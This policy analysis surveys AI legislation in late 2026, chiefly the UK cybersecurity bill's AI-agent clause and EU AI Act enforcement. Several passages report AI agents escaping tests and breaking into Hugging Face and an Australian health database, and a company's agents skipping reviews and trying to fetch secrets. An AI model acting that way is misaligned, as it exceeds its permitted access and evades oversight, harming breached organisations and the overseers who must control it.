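With no AI bill to amend, members of both Houses turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services such as health, energy and water. Twelve regulators enforce the existing rules, each in its own sector, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raise fines, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains. The May 2026 King's Speech carried the bill over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

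That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency "kill switch" amendment, which would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the plan and that the government had not endorsed it.

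Sobel's power would work only on machines in the UK. It could stop an attack run from a British data centre, but not an agent on a server in Texas. Europe has only a small share of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so the power would not cover most of the systems that might cause such an emergency.

The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. Four days earlier the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, and British users were still cut off. MPs nevertheless rejected an amendment requiring the government to publish a strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the result as 255 votes to 77.

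In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones then proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. According to an amendment list that the UK Parliament published in August, the aim was to find out whether the bill covered language models and AI agents at all. Clement-Jones also proposed a clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for UK AISI, which appears in another of Parliament's lists.

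Lord Tarassenko proposed three more amendments on statutory powers for the institute, citing the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the separate regulators because he thought the bill left too much of the economy uncovered. The government rejected a single regulator but was making extensive changes of its own. The technology department that had sponsored the bill no longer existed, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which took over the bill, proposed 64 amendments.

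Statutory powers would let UK AISI require access to a model, and a company that refused would be breaking the law. Developers now discuss their models' flaws with the institute fairly freely, and they might say less to an inspector. That is a real drawback, but the US block on foreign testing in September 2026 showed how easily informal access can be lost. Legal powers might not have changed the outcome, but they would at least have obliged Anthropic to give the institute an answer.

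Sobel tried again on 8 September with a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Narayan's speech of 12 October

Narayan set out those narrower measures in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, three weeks after Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered its health database. He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that attackers would breach British defences too, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

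His position on legislation had changed, and he now said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Sixteen companies had promised much the same at Seoul in 2024, but two years later the minister could still only ask them to do it, because Parliament had given him no power to require it.

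In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, listed what the government would do:

- It would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments.
- It would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, with UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) involved in the work.
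- It would consider how to strengthen the rules in the cybersecurity bill against AI attacks and loss of control, including ways to identify and report near misses.
- It would explore how British expertise in hardware could help with verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built or runs a system without having to take its word.

Most of these measures prepare the state for accidents that companies may cause. They are useful, and a government can carry them out without the agreement of US companies or the US government. The exception is the hardening programme, which depends on access to frontier models. Most of those models are American, and the June order showed that Britain could lose access to them in an evening. Only the item on the cybersecurity bill could place a new duty on a developer.

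Narayan also said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. This is the argument for the bill Labour promised in 2024, and he used it to support UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists but still needs the companies' agreement.

### The amendment on AI agents

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government plans to consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, which is detailed rules that ministers make under an existing act, usually with much less debate than a bill receives. Developers will therefore have to wait for some of the provisions that matter most to them.

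The Lords added the clause to the bill. In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, the technology chief of the security company HelmGuard, says the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Ministers at Seoul had recorded a similar worry, which will be reflected in British law if Parliament passes the bill.

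Critics disagree about whether the clause does too much or too little. Smith, writing before the Lords debated it, argues that it would let Britain regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, officials could inspect a company, test its systems and make it test its own models, and ministers could impose sanctions if it refused. A developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier because a power company or data centre used its model or something built on it. The developer of an open-weight model might not know who those users were.

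Miller calls the bill as a whole a good start but says it is "barely scratching the surface" of the problem. He describes how HelmGuard's own agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so it caused no incident. He writes that the bill would leave reporting such a near miss voluntary. He also objects to the clause itself, arguing that a company cannot lose oversight it never had and that most businesses do not know what their agents are doing. His company has a commercial interest in businesses watching their agents more closely, but Narayan had also singled out near misses a week before the government tabled the clause.

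These criticisms are compatible. Smith is mainly worried about which companies the clause covers, and Miller about what has to happen before the government can use it. A clause can cover every developer in the world and still be unusable until an agent has caused damage. Smith and Miller also wrote roughly a month apart, and the clause may have changed in the meantime.

Foreign reach alone is a weak objection. As Smith points out, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so a clause limited to British companies would have covered almost none of the developers it needed to. The breadth of the officials' discretion is a fairer concern. If they could inspect any supplier's model at any time, the clause would amount to general AI regulation inside a cybersecurity bill. Miller describes something closer to an accident investigation, and Telecompaper describes the purpose the same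 way.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny has held up better. She objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, and she expected a single Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs debated the bill again in late November, but when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Her question was about the clause's basic purpose, not a technical point that a minister could reasonably need to check.

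In an incident like Australia's, such as an OpenAI agent breaking into a British hospital's network, the government could presumably use the clause to find out from OpenAI what had happened. But somebody would have to notice the break-in first, and in Australia detection and disclosure took months. The critics' accounts don't suggest that the clause would make developers submit models for testing before release, the main point of the bill ministers planned in 2024.

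The bill was not yet law at the start of December. The government was still promising to pass it and to table one more amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. Telecompaper also reports a change that would allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which work with UK AISI in the Network, are outside this group.

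### Budget money and the call for a regulator

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

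Downing Street has since given a larger figure of £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not UK AISI's budget alone.

More money will let UK AISI hire people and run more tests, and it supports the UK's role as coordinator of the Network. But funding doesn't give the institute a right of access to a model, and it was already well funded when it lost access to one in September.

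On 18 November a House of Commons committee called for an AI safety bill and a regulator. The recommendation is close to what Labour offered voters in 2024, but such committees can only put pressure on ministers, not bind them. A dedicated regulator could require tests before release and collect reports of near misses, and the cybersecurity clause appears to do neither, but a regulator would take time to set up. The government had already turned down a single regulator for cybersecurity, and when Burnham spoke about AI on 30 November he promised neither a bill nor a regulator.

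### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, in which senior MPs question the prime minister, that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack suggested the use of AI tools. The attack had disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, a few days earlier. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating his statement as a forensic finding, since the government has not identified the tools and the investigation continues.

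His larger concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and asked UK AISI to publish its briefing letter to him. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. These figures measure skill at cyber tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that AI could soon do AI research alone.

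The DWP attack is weaker support for his argument. The NCSC said that attackers had recently been exploiting weaknesses that were not new, and that AI tools gave them speed, persistence and low cost but no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Better-maintained software would help against such attacks whether or not governments agree on frontier AI. The cybersecurity bill would help too, though the promised review shows the government had not yet decided whether to cover departments such as the DWP.

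Burnham asked for urgent international agreement on what he called four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

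He wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, the group of major economies, which the UK will chair in 2027. He also offered other countries UK AISI's expertise and asked the companies to work with it on new standards. UK AISI is to publish details of these international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

Two of the guardrails could become rules fairly directly. California already requires incident reports, and Illinois will require independent audits. Human control is harder to require because reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind what the agents can do, according to the UN's scientific panel. A government can require a developer to be able to stop its system, but legislation can't solve the technical problem. The last guardrail, apart from the part about bad actors, only expresses a hope.

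Britain has not enacted these rules for frontier developers itself. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told IT Pro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating there and "shouldn't need their permission". Burnham could reply that a British law might lead developers to release models late in Britain without making them safer elsewhere, while a G20 agreement could include both the United States and China. But other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not imposed after two years.

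The G20 works by consensus, so the compact needs Washington's agreement, and Kratsios has rejected global governance of AI outright. The administration may object less to the compact's content than to its form. In the White House Accord, six American companies accepted an independent auditor, which resembles Burnham's call for outside checks, and Trump has talked of joint guardrails with Xi. The United States has also signed texts at the G7 and in New Delhi that left decisions to governments and companies. Washington might accept a compact on the same terms if it were built on UK AISI's test standards and voluntary incident reports. It probably would not accept one that obliged developers to submit to independent checks, at least while the administration holds to what Kratsios told the Security Council in September.

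## The European Union: the AI Act, its delays and its enforcement

The EU already has the kind of law that Labour promised British voters in 2024. Its AI Act has placed binding duties on frontier developers since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, the EU postponed a different part of the Act but left the duties on frontier developers in place.

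### Duties on general-purpose AI models

Most of the AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, has duties because the software is used in hiring. Frontier developers come under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. The chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

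Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build products on it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk". This category includes models too small to fall under California's SB 53. Under *Article 55*, developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

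Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The extra time matters little for frontier models, because companies replace their best models within months.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts worked out the details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by the end of July 2026.)

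Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by the time the duties began in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code is legal and leaves a developer's duties unchanged. Under Article 55, a developer of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta therefore has to make its case without a template the Commission has already accepted. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

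The difference could matter most for outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act requires developers to have outside experts test very capable models. But CSIS finds no such requirement in the Act's text. The Code calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta could argue that it doesn't need one, and the Commission would then have to decide whether tests by Meta's own staff were adequate.

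### What the Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it moved the duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used for sensitive purposes or as safety components of regulated products. The main dates are now as follows:

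| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
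| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation's recitals, which give the reasons for it, cite late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. The Commission first proposed linking the new dates to the readiness of the standards, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies cannot count on another extension if the standards are late again.

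The postponement will have some permanent effects. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a recruitment tool launched in 2027 could stay exempt for years. This loosens the Act for particular uses of AI, but not for the development of frontier models.

### The Commission's powers and their limits

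The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now do the following:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model, with its own staff or through independent experts
- require a developer to reduce a model's risks
- restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

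The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds for fines, which include intentional or negligent breaches, misleading answers and refusing access to a model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission's powers work in practice. Evaluators can ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the machines that run it, up to the access that the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging that would show what they are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel,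 reduce or increase the fine.

These powers go well beyond those in the American state laws or in Britain. California cannot stop a release, and UK AISI cannot require a test. But an American block on foreign testing, like the one reported in September, could still obstruct an EU evaluation.

The AI Office's staffing is weaker than its legal powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical specialists. In a report cited by Lawfare, the non-profit Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced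 models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On its advice site for companies, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice", to be used before its formal powers. Since 2 August it has taken two clearly documented formal steps against developers of general-purpose models, both requests for information.

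The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

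The Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but under Article 91, developers of general-purpose models "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

In a second step on 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

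dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the attacks, and Virkkunen spoke about requests at a summit in Dublin days later. Both probably referred to the August letters rather than a separate request, because in November Virkkunen described only the August round and the new questions.

Virkkunen said in November that requests always come first and that investigations could follow, so several outlets were premature in calling the October requests an investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced any proceedings for a fine, compulsory evaluation or recall under its new powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 2 December, when the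 ban on sexual deepfakes took effect, the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The November questions showed a weakness in the reporting duty. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

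In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups made a similar complaint about the Act as a whole. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

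### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The first legal dispute may be over whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

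The official's reading would let the Commission act when a model escapes and harms Europeans, as the public would surely expect. But if the rules start to apply only when the model gets out, the developer had no duty under them to secure the test beforehand, so it would be hard to fine the company for failing to do so.

The Commission has a better argument in the rest of the Act. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a systemic-risk model, so at least one duty begins before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other models on the European market and have signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks more broadly. But neither point settles whether a court would uphold a fine over an unreleased model. The Commission could still ask about such a model while assessing the company's overall risk management, which may be one reason its first requests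 covered security and monitoring as well as the break-ins.

### Pressure from Washington

In public, the Trump administration has mostly criticised European laws other than the AI Act. Vance attacked the Digital Services Act and the GDPR in Paris. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower US tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

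These threats could still affect the AI Act. Most of the frontier developers it covers are American, and opposing such rules abroad is part of CAISI's job. A threat to chip exports would be especially serious for Europe, which has little AI computing infrastructure of its own.

The Commission has answered that its legislation is not up for negotiation, and it has broadly acted accordingly on frontier AI. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite the EU-US technology dialogue in mid-2026. In July, a few weeks before it gained the power to fine American companies over AI, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, as etailment reports. The timing suggests that the Commission is not afraid to penalise American companies.

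The American companies have not openly followed their government's line either. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), OpenAI says it is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, and Microsoft has changed its internal governance and risk management. Even Meta promised to work with the AI Office, though on labelling AI-generated content and not on the Code it had refused. These are the companies' own accounts, and a promise to cooperate is less of a burden than a finding that a model is unsafe. Still, a company that intended to challenge the whole Act would have little reason to make such statements.

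### Is Europe converging on Washington?

The Atlantic Council sees "growing alignment" between the American approach to AI and that of US partners. Its evidence includes the proposed Omnibus and EU strategies for spreading the use of AI in industry and science. But it cautions that many partners also want "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over their own data and infrastructure. It wrote this in early 2026, before the Omnibus became law and before the Commission could fine a frontier developer.

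The claim is right about economic aims, since European governments, like Washington, want faster adoption of AI and fewer burdens on business. It is much less convincing about frontier AI, because the Omnibus did not change the duties that apply to it. Lawfare points out that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The range of beneficiaries also fits domestic causes better than American pressure. If Washington had dictated the changes, they would probably have mainly helped OpenAI, Google, Meta and the other large American developers. Instead, the delay helps anyone who makes or uses high-risk systems, including European banks, employers and manufacturers of medical devices. The official reasons for the delay were late standards and slow national authorities. These are weak evidence by themselves, because legislators would hardly have cited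 a tariff threat. But dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, before Trump's threat in August. They also wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, but the EU refused this to both its own industry and Washington.

The timing is consistent with some American influence. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause in the Act, but by November it was proposing one. American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. Trade pressure may have made it easier to agree on a postponement that European industry already wanted, although there is no direct evidence of this.

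The EU and the US are moving apart on international AI rules, which Washington rejects. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact but had not persuaded Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. On 1 December, ministers from several member states called for an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico. Hungary, which had earlier proposed placing external evaluators inside AI laboratories, wanted the EU to take a common position.

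The EU's rules for frontier AI most closely resemble the US state laws that the Trump administration wants to override, so any convergence is with the states rather than the federal government.

American pressure would be harder to detect in enforcement than in legislation, because the Commission could leave every duty in force and never fine anyone. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was wary of Washington, short of staff or held back by a weak legal case. Four months of dialogue and questions is too short a period to suggest American pressure, particularly as the incidents raise an untested point of law. The Commission has had the replies to its August requests since at least early November. If they show serious breaches and it still opens no proceedings, the Atlantic Council's claim will have more support than the text of the Omnibus gives it now.

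## Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia

The Atlantic Council describes US partners as turning away from new rules, which fits Canada better than the EU. Canada let its AI bill lapse and has no plan for another. Three other allies responded differently to the same US administration. Japan passed a law without penalties, South Korea put safety duties on the largest models, and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory rules in December 2025 but promised new ones eleven months later.

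In early December 2026 a frontier developer faced the following rules in the four countries:

| Country | AI-specific duties in force | Penalties | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A duty on all AI businesses to cooperate with government measures | None | A review of the Act, with no fixed date |
| South Korea | Risk management, user protection and reports to the science ministry for the largest models | Fines, after a grace period | End of the grace period |
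| Canada | None for frontier models | None | Privacy and online safety bills |
| Australia | None for frontier models | None | A bill in 2027 |

### Japan

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Cabinet Office said the reasons for the law were that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about the technology.

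Most of the Act tells the government what to do. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), has articles on research, shared computing facilities, education and a national AI plan. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that includes the whole cabinet. Three articles matter most to developers:

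- Under Article 7, companies that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Universities and research institutes need only endeavour to cooperate.
- Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms. This gives the Hiroshima Process a route into domestic policy.
- Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. It may also take "other necessary measures".

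The Act sets no threshold for large models and no duty to test them. A company that refused to cooperate would breach Article 7, but the Act gives officials no power to fine or otherwise punish it. A ministry would probably need a clearer legal basis than the broad phrase "other necessary measures" before it banned a model.

If an OpenAI agent broke into a Japanese ministry's website, the Act would let the government study the case, ask OpenAI for help and advise it on what to change. Any tougher measure would have to come from other laws, such as those on computer crime. The Act does not mention foreign companies, but parliamentary discussions showed that lawmakers expected it to apply to them, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Guidance works best on companies that want to stay on good terms with the ministries, and an American developer with Japanese customers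 has some reason to want that.

Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* reports that Japan's government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. Parliament approved the softer law three months after Vance's speech in Paris, so American influence is possible. But Japan had already sided with the Biden administration against binding private companies through the Council of Europe treaty, so its reluctance predates Trump's return. The Technology Prosperity Deal that Japan signed with Washington in October 2025 cannot explain the Act, which was already in force.

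The government must review the Act in light of international trends and other changes, and then take any measures it considers necessary as a result. Such a review could consider the events of 2026, including the US order in June that cut Japanese users off from two Anthropic models. The Act gave the Japanese government no power to influence that order, though a stricter Japanese law would not have kept the models online either.

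### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, and took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the law covers only "high-impact" uses of AI, the safety of "high-performance" AI, and transparency about generative AI. The science ministry says the law is mainly meant to help the domestic AI industry grow, with some basic safeguards. Jie calls South Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems, though the EU, a bloc of countries, began applying its own duties five months earlier.

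South Korea's AI Basic Act treats a system as high-performance if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total, the same figure used in California and in Biden's revoked order. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold in operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of computation used in training. The cumulative threshold is more reliable because Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes it from the ministry's notice.

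According to Cooley, companies responsible for such systems may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* added incident management and reporting deadlines. It also used risk-based criteria alongside the computing threshold, so a model above the threshold might still be exempt. Cooley was still waiting for more detail five days after the Act took effect. A frontier model used in a hospital, for example, might be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then come under two sets of rules.

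Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they meet any of three conditions, which ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists:

- total annual revenue above 1 trillion won
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won
- at least one million daily users in South Korea

IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls this threshold exceptionally high. It is high for a start-up, but the largest American developers easily meet the revenue condition. The representative gives the ministry someone in South Korea to hold responsible for answering its letters, which matters when the company's engineers and lawyers are in San Francisco.

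The same article says that very few models will ever qualify because of the computing threshold. In 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model qualified yet. By CSIS's count, at least three models were above the identical American threshold by May 2026. That is still very few, but the article's prediction will probably become outdated, because each generation of frontier models has tended to use more computing than the last.

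Enforcement is the weaker part of South Korea's law. The science minister can investigate companies, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, but the government granted a grace period on fines. When the duties took effect in January, companies therefore faced little financial penalty for breaching them. The grace period helps American developers, but it also helps South Korean ones such as Naver and Samsung, so a ministry that wants to build up its own industry would have reason to grant it without foreign pressure.

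American influence could not easily have shaped the Act itself, because legislators had settled its contents before the new administration acted. There was more room for influence while the ministry was writing the detailed rules. In October 2025 CCIA, the American trade group that also campaigns for federal preemption, objected to the draft rules on transparency, impact assessments and the choice of high-impact systems (CCIA 2025). This was corporate lobbying, and most of it concerned uses of AI rather than the safety of frontier models. The threshold for frontier models was already in the September draft, so it did not result from CCIA's comments.

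In its export guidance *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their compliance with the law before they launch a product. An export office would give that advice about almost any foreign law, so it does not show that Washington approved of this one or refrained from opposing it in private.

### Canada

Under Justin Trudeau, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, boasted that the country might be the first to regulate AI by statute (paNOW, 2025). His Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 when Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and the government bills still before it.

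paNOW links what followed to Washington. It describes Vance's speech in Paris as the start of a global change in attitudes, which reached Canada a month later when Mark Carney replaced Trudeau. But the bill had died before Vance spoke, and indeed before he took office. His speech might help to explain why Carney's government did not revive it. A sequence of events is all that paNOW offers for the connection, however, and a new prime minister often drops his predecessor's unfinished bills.

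Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation (Geist, 2026, *AI for All, Details to Follow*). On 4 June 2026 he published a national strategy called "AI for All". According to the law firm Miller Thomson, the strategy confirms that the government is not considering a comprehensive AI law for now. Geist finds plenty of spending in the strategy but few of the difficult policy decisions. The government is relying on new privacy rules and a second attempt at online safety legislation.

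Canada's privacy bill, C-36, has had its first reading. The *AI Governance Tracker*, an online list of Canadian policy events, says the bill would regulate automated decisions and set up a commission for digital safety and data protection. The rules on automated decisions could affect a bank that uses a model to refuse loans. The tracker's description includes no requirement for frontier developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report an escaped agent.

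Some Canadian lawyers attribute the change to the size of Canada's economy. One of them, Laver, told Canadian Lawyer, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, that companies had feared the old bill might be stricter than the EU's AI Act. He thought a "middle power" would struggle to keep AI developers if it had the toughest rules. This is a form of American influence, because the companies he wants to keep could move to the United States, but it requires no threat from Washington and would apply under any president whose rules were lighter than Canada's.

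*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* suggests that the government wants to depend less on American suppliers. In his foreword, Solomon promises "sovereign" AI and new alliances among like-minded countries, so that Canadians have a choice of tools. Canada is pursuing this by spending money and finding partners, while leaving the developers it depends on unregulated.

### Australia

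Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI and considered both a framework law and a single AI act. The proposal drew more than 300 responses. Industry warned that the guardrails could hold back productivity and innovation, and the government decided not to proceed "at this time", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies instead on existing laws, with targeted new ones where needed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

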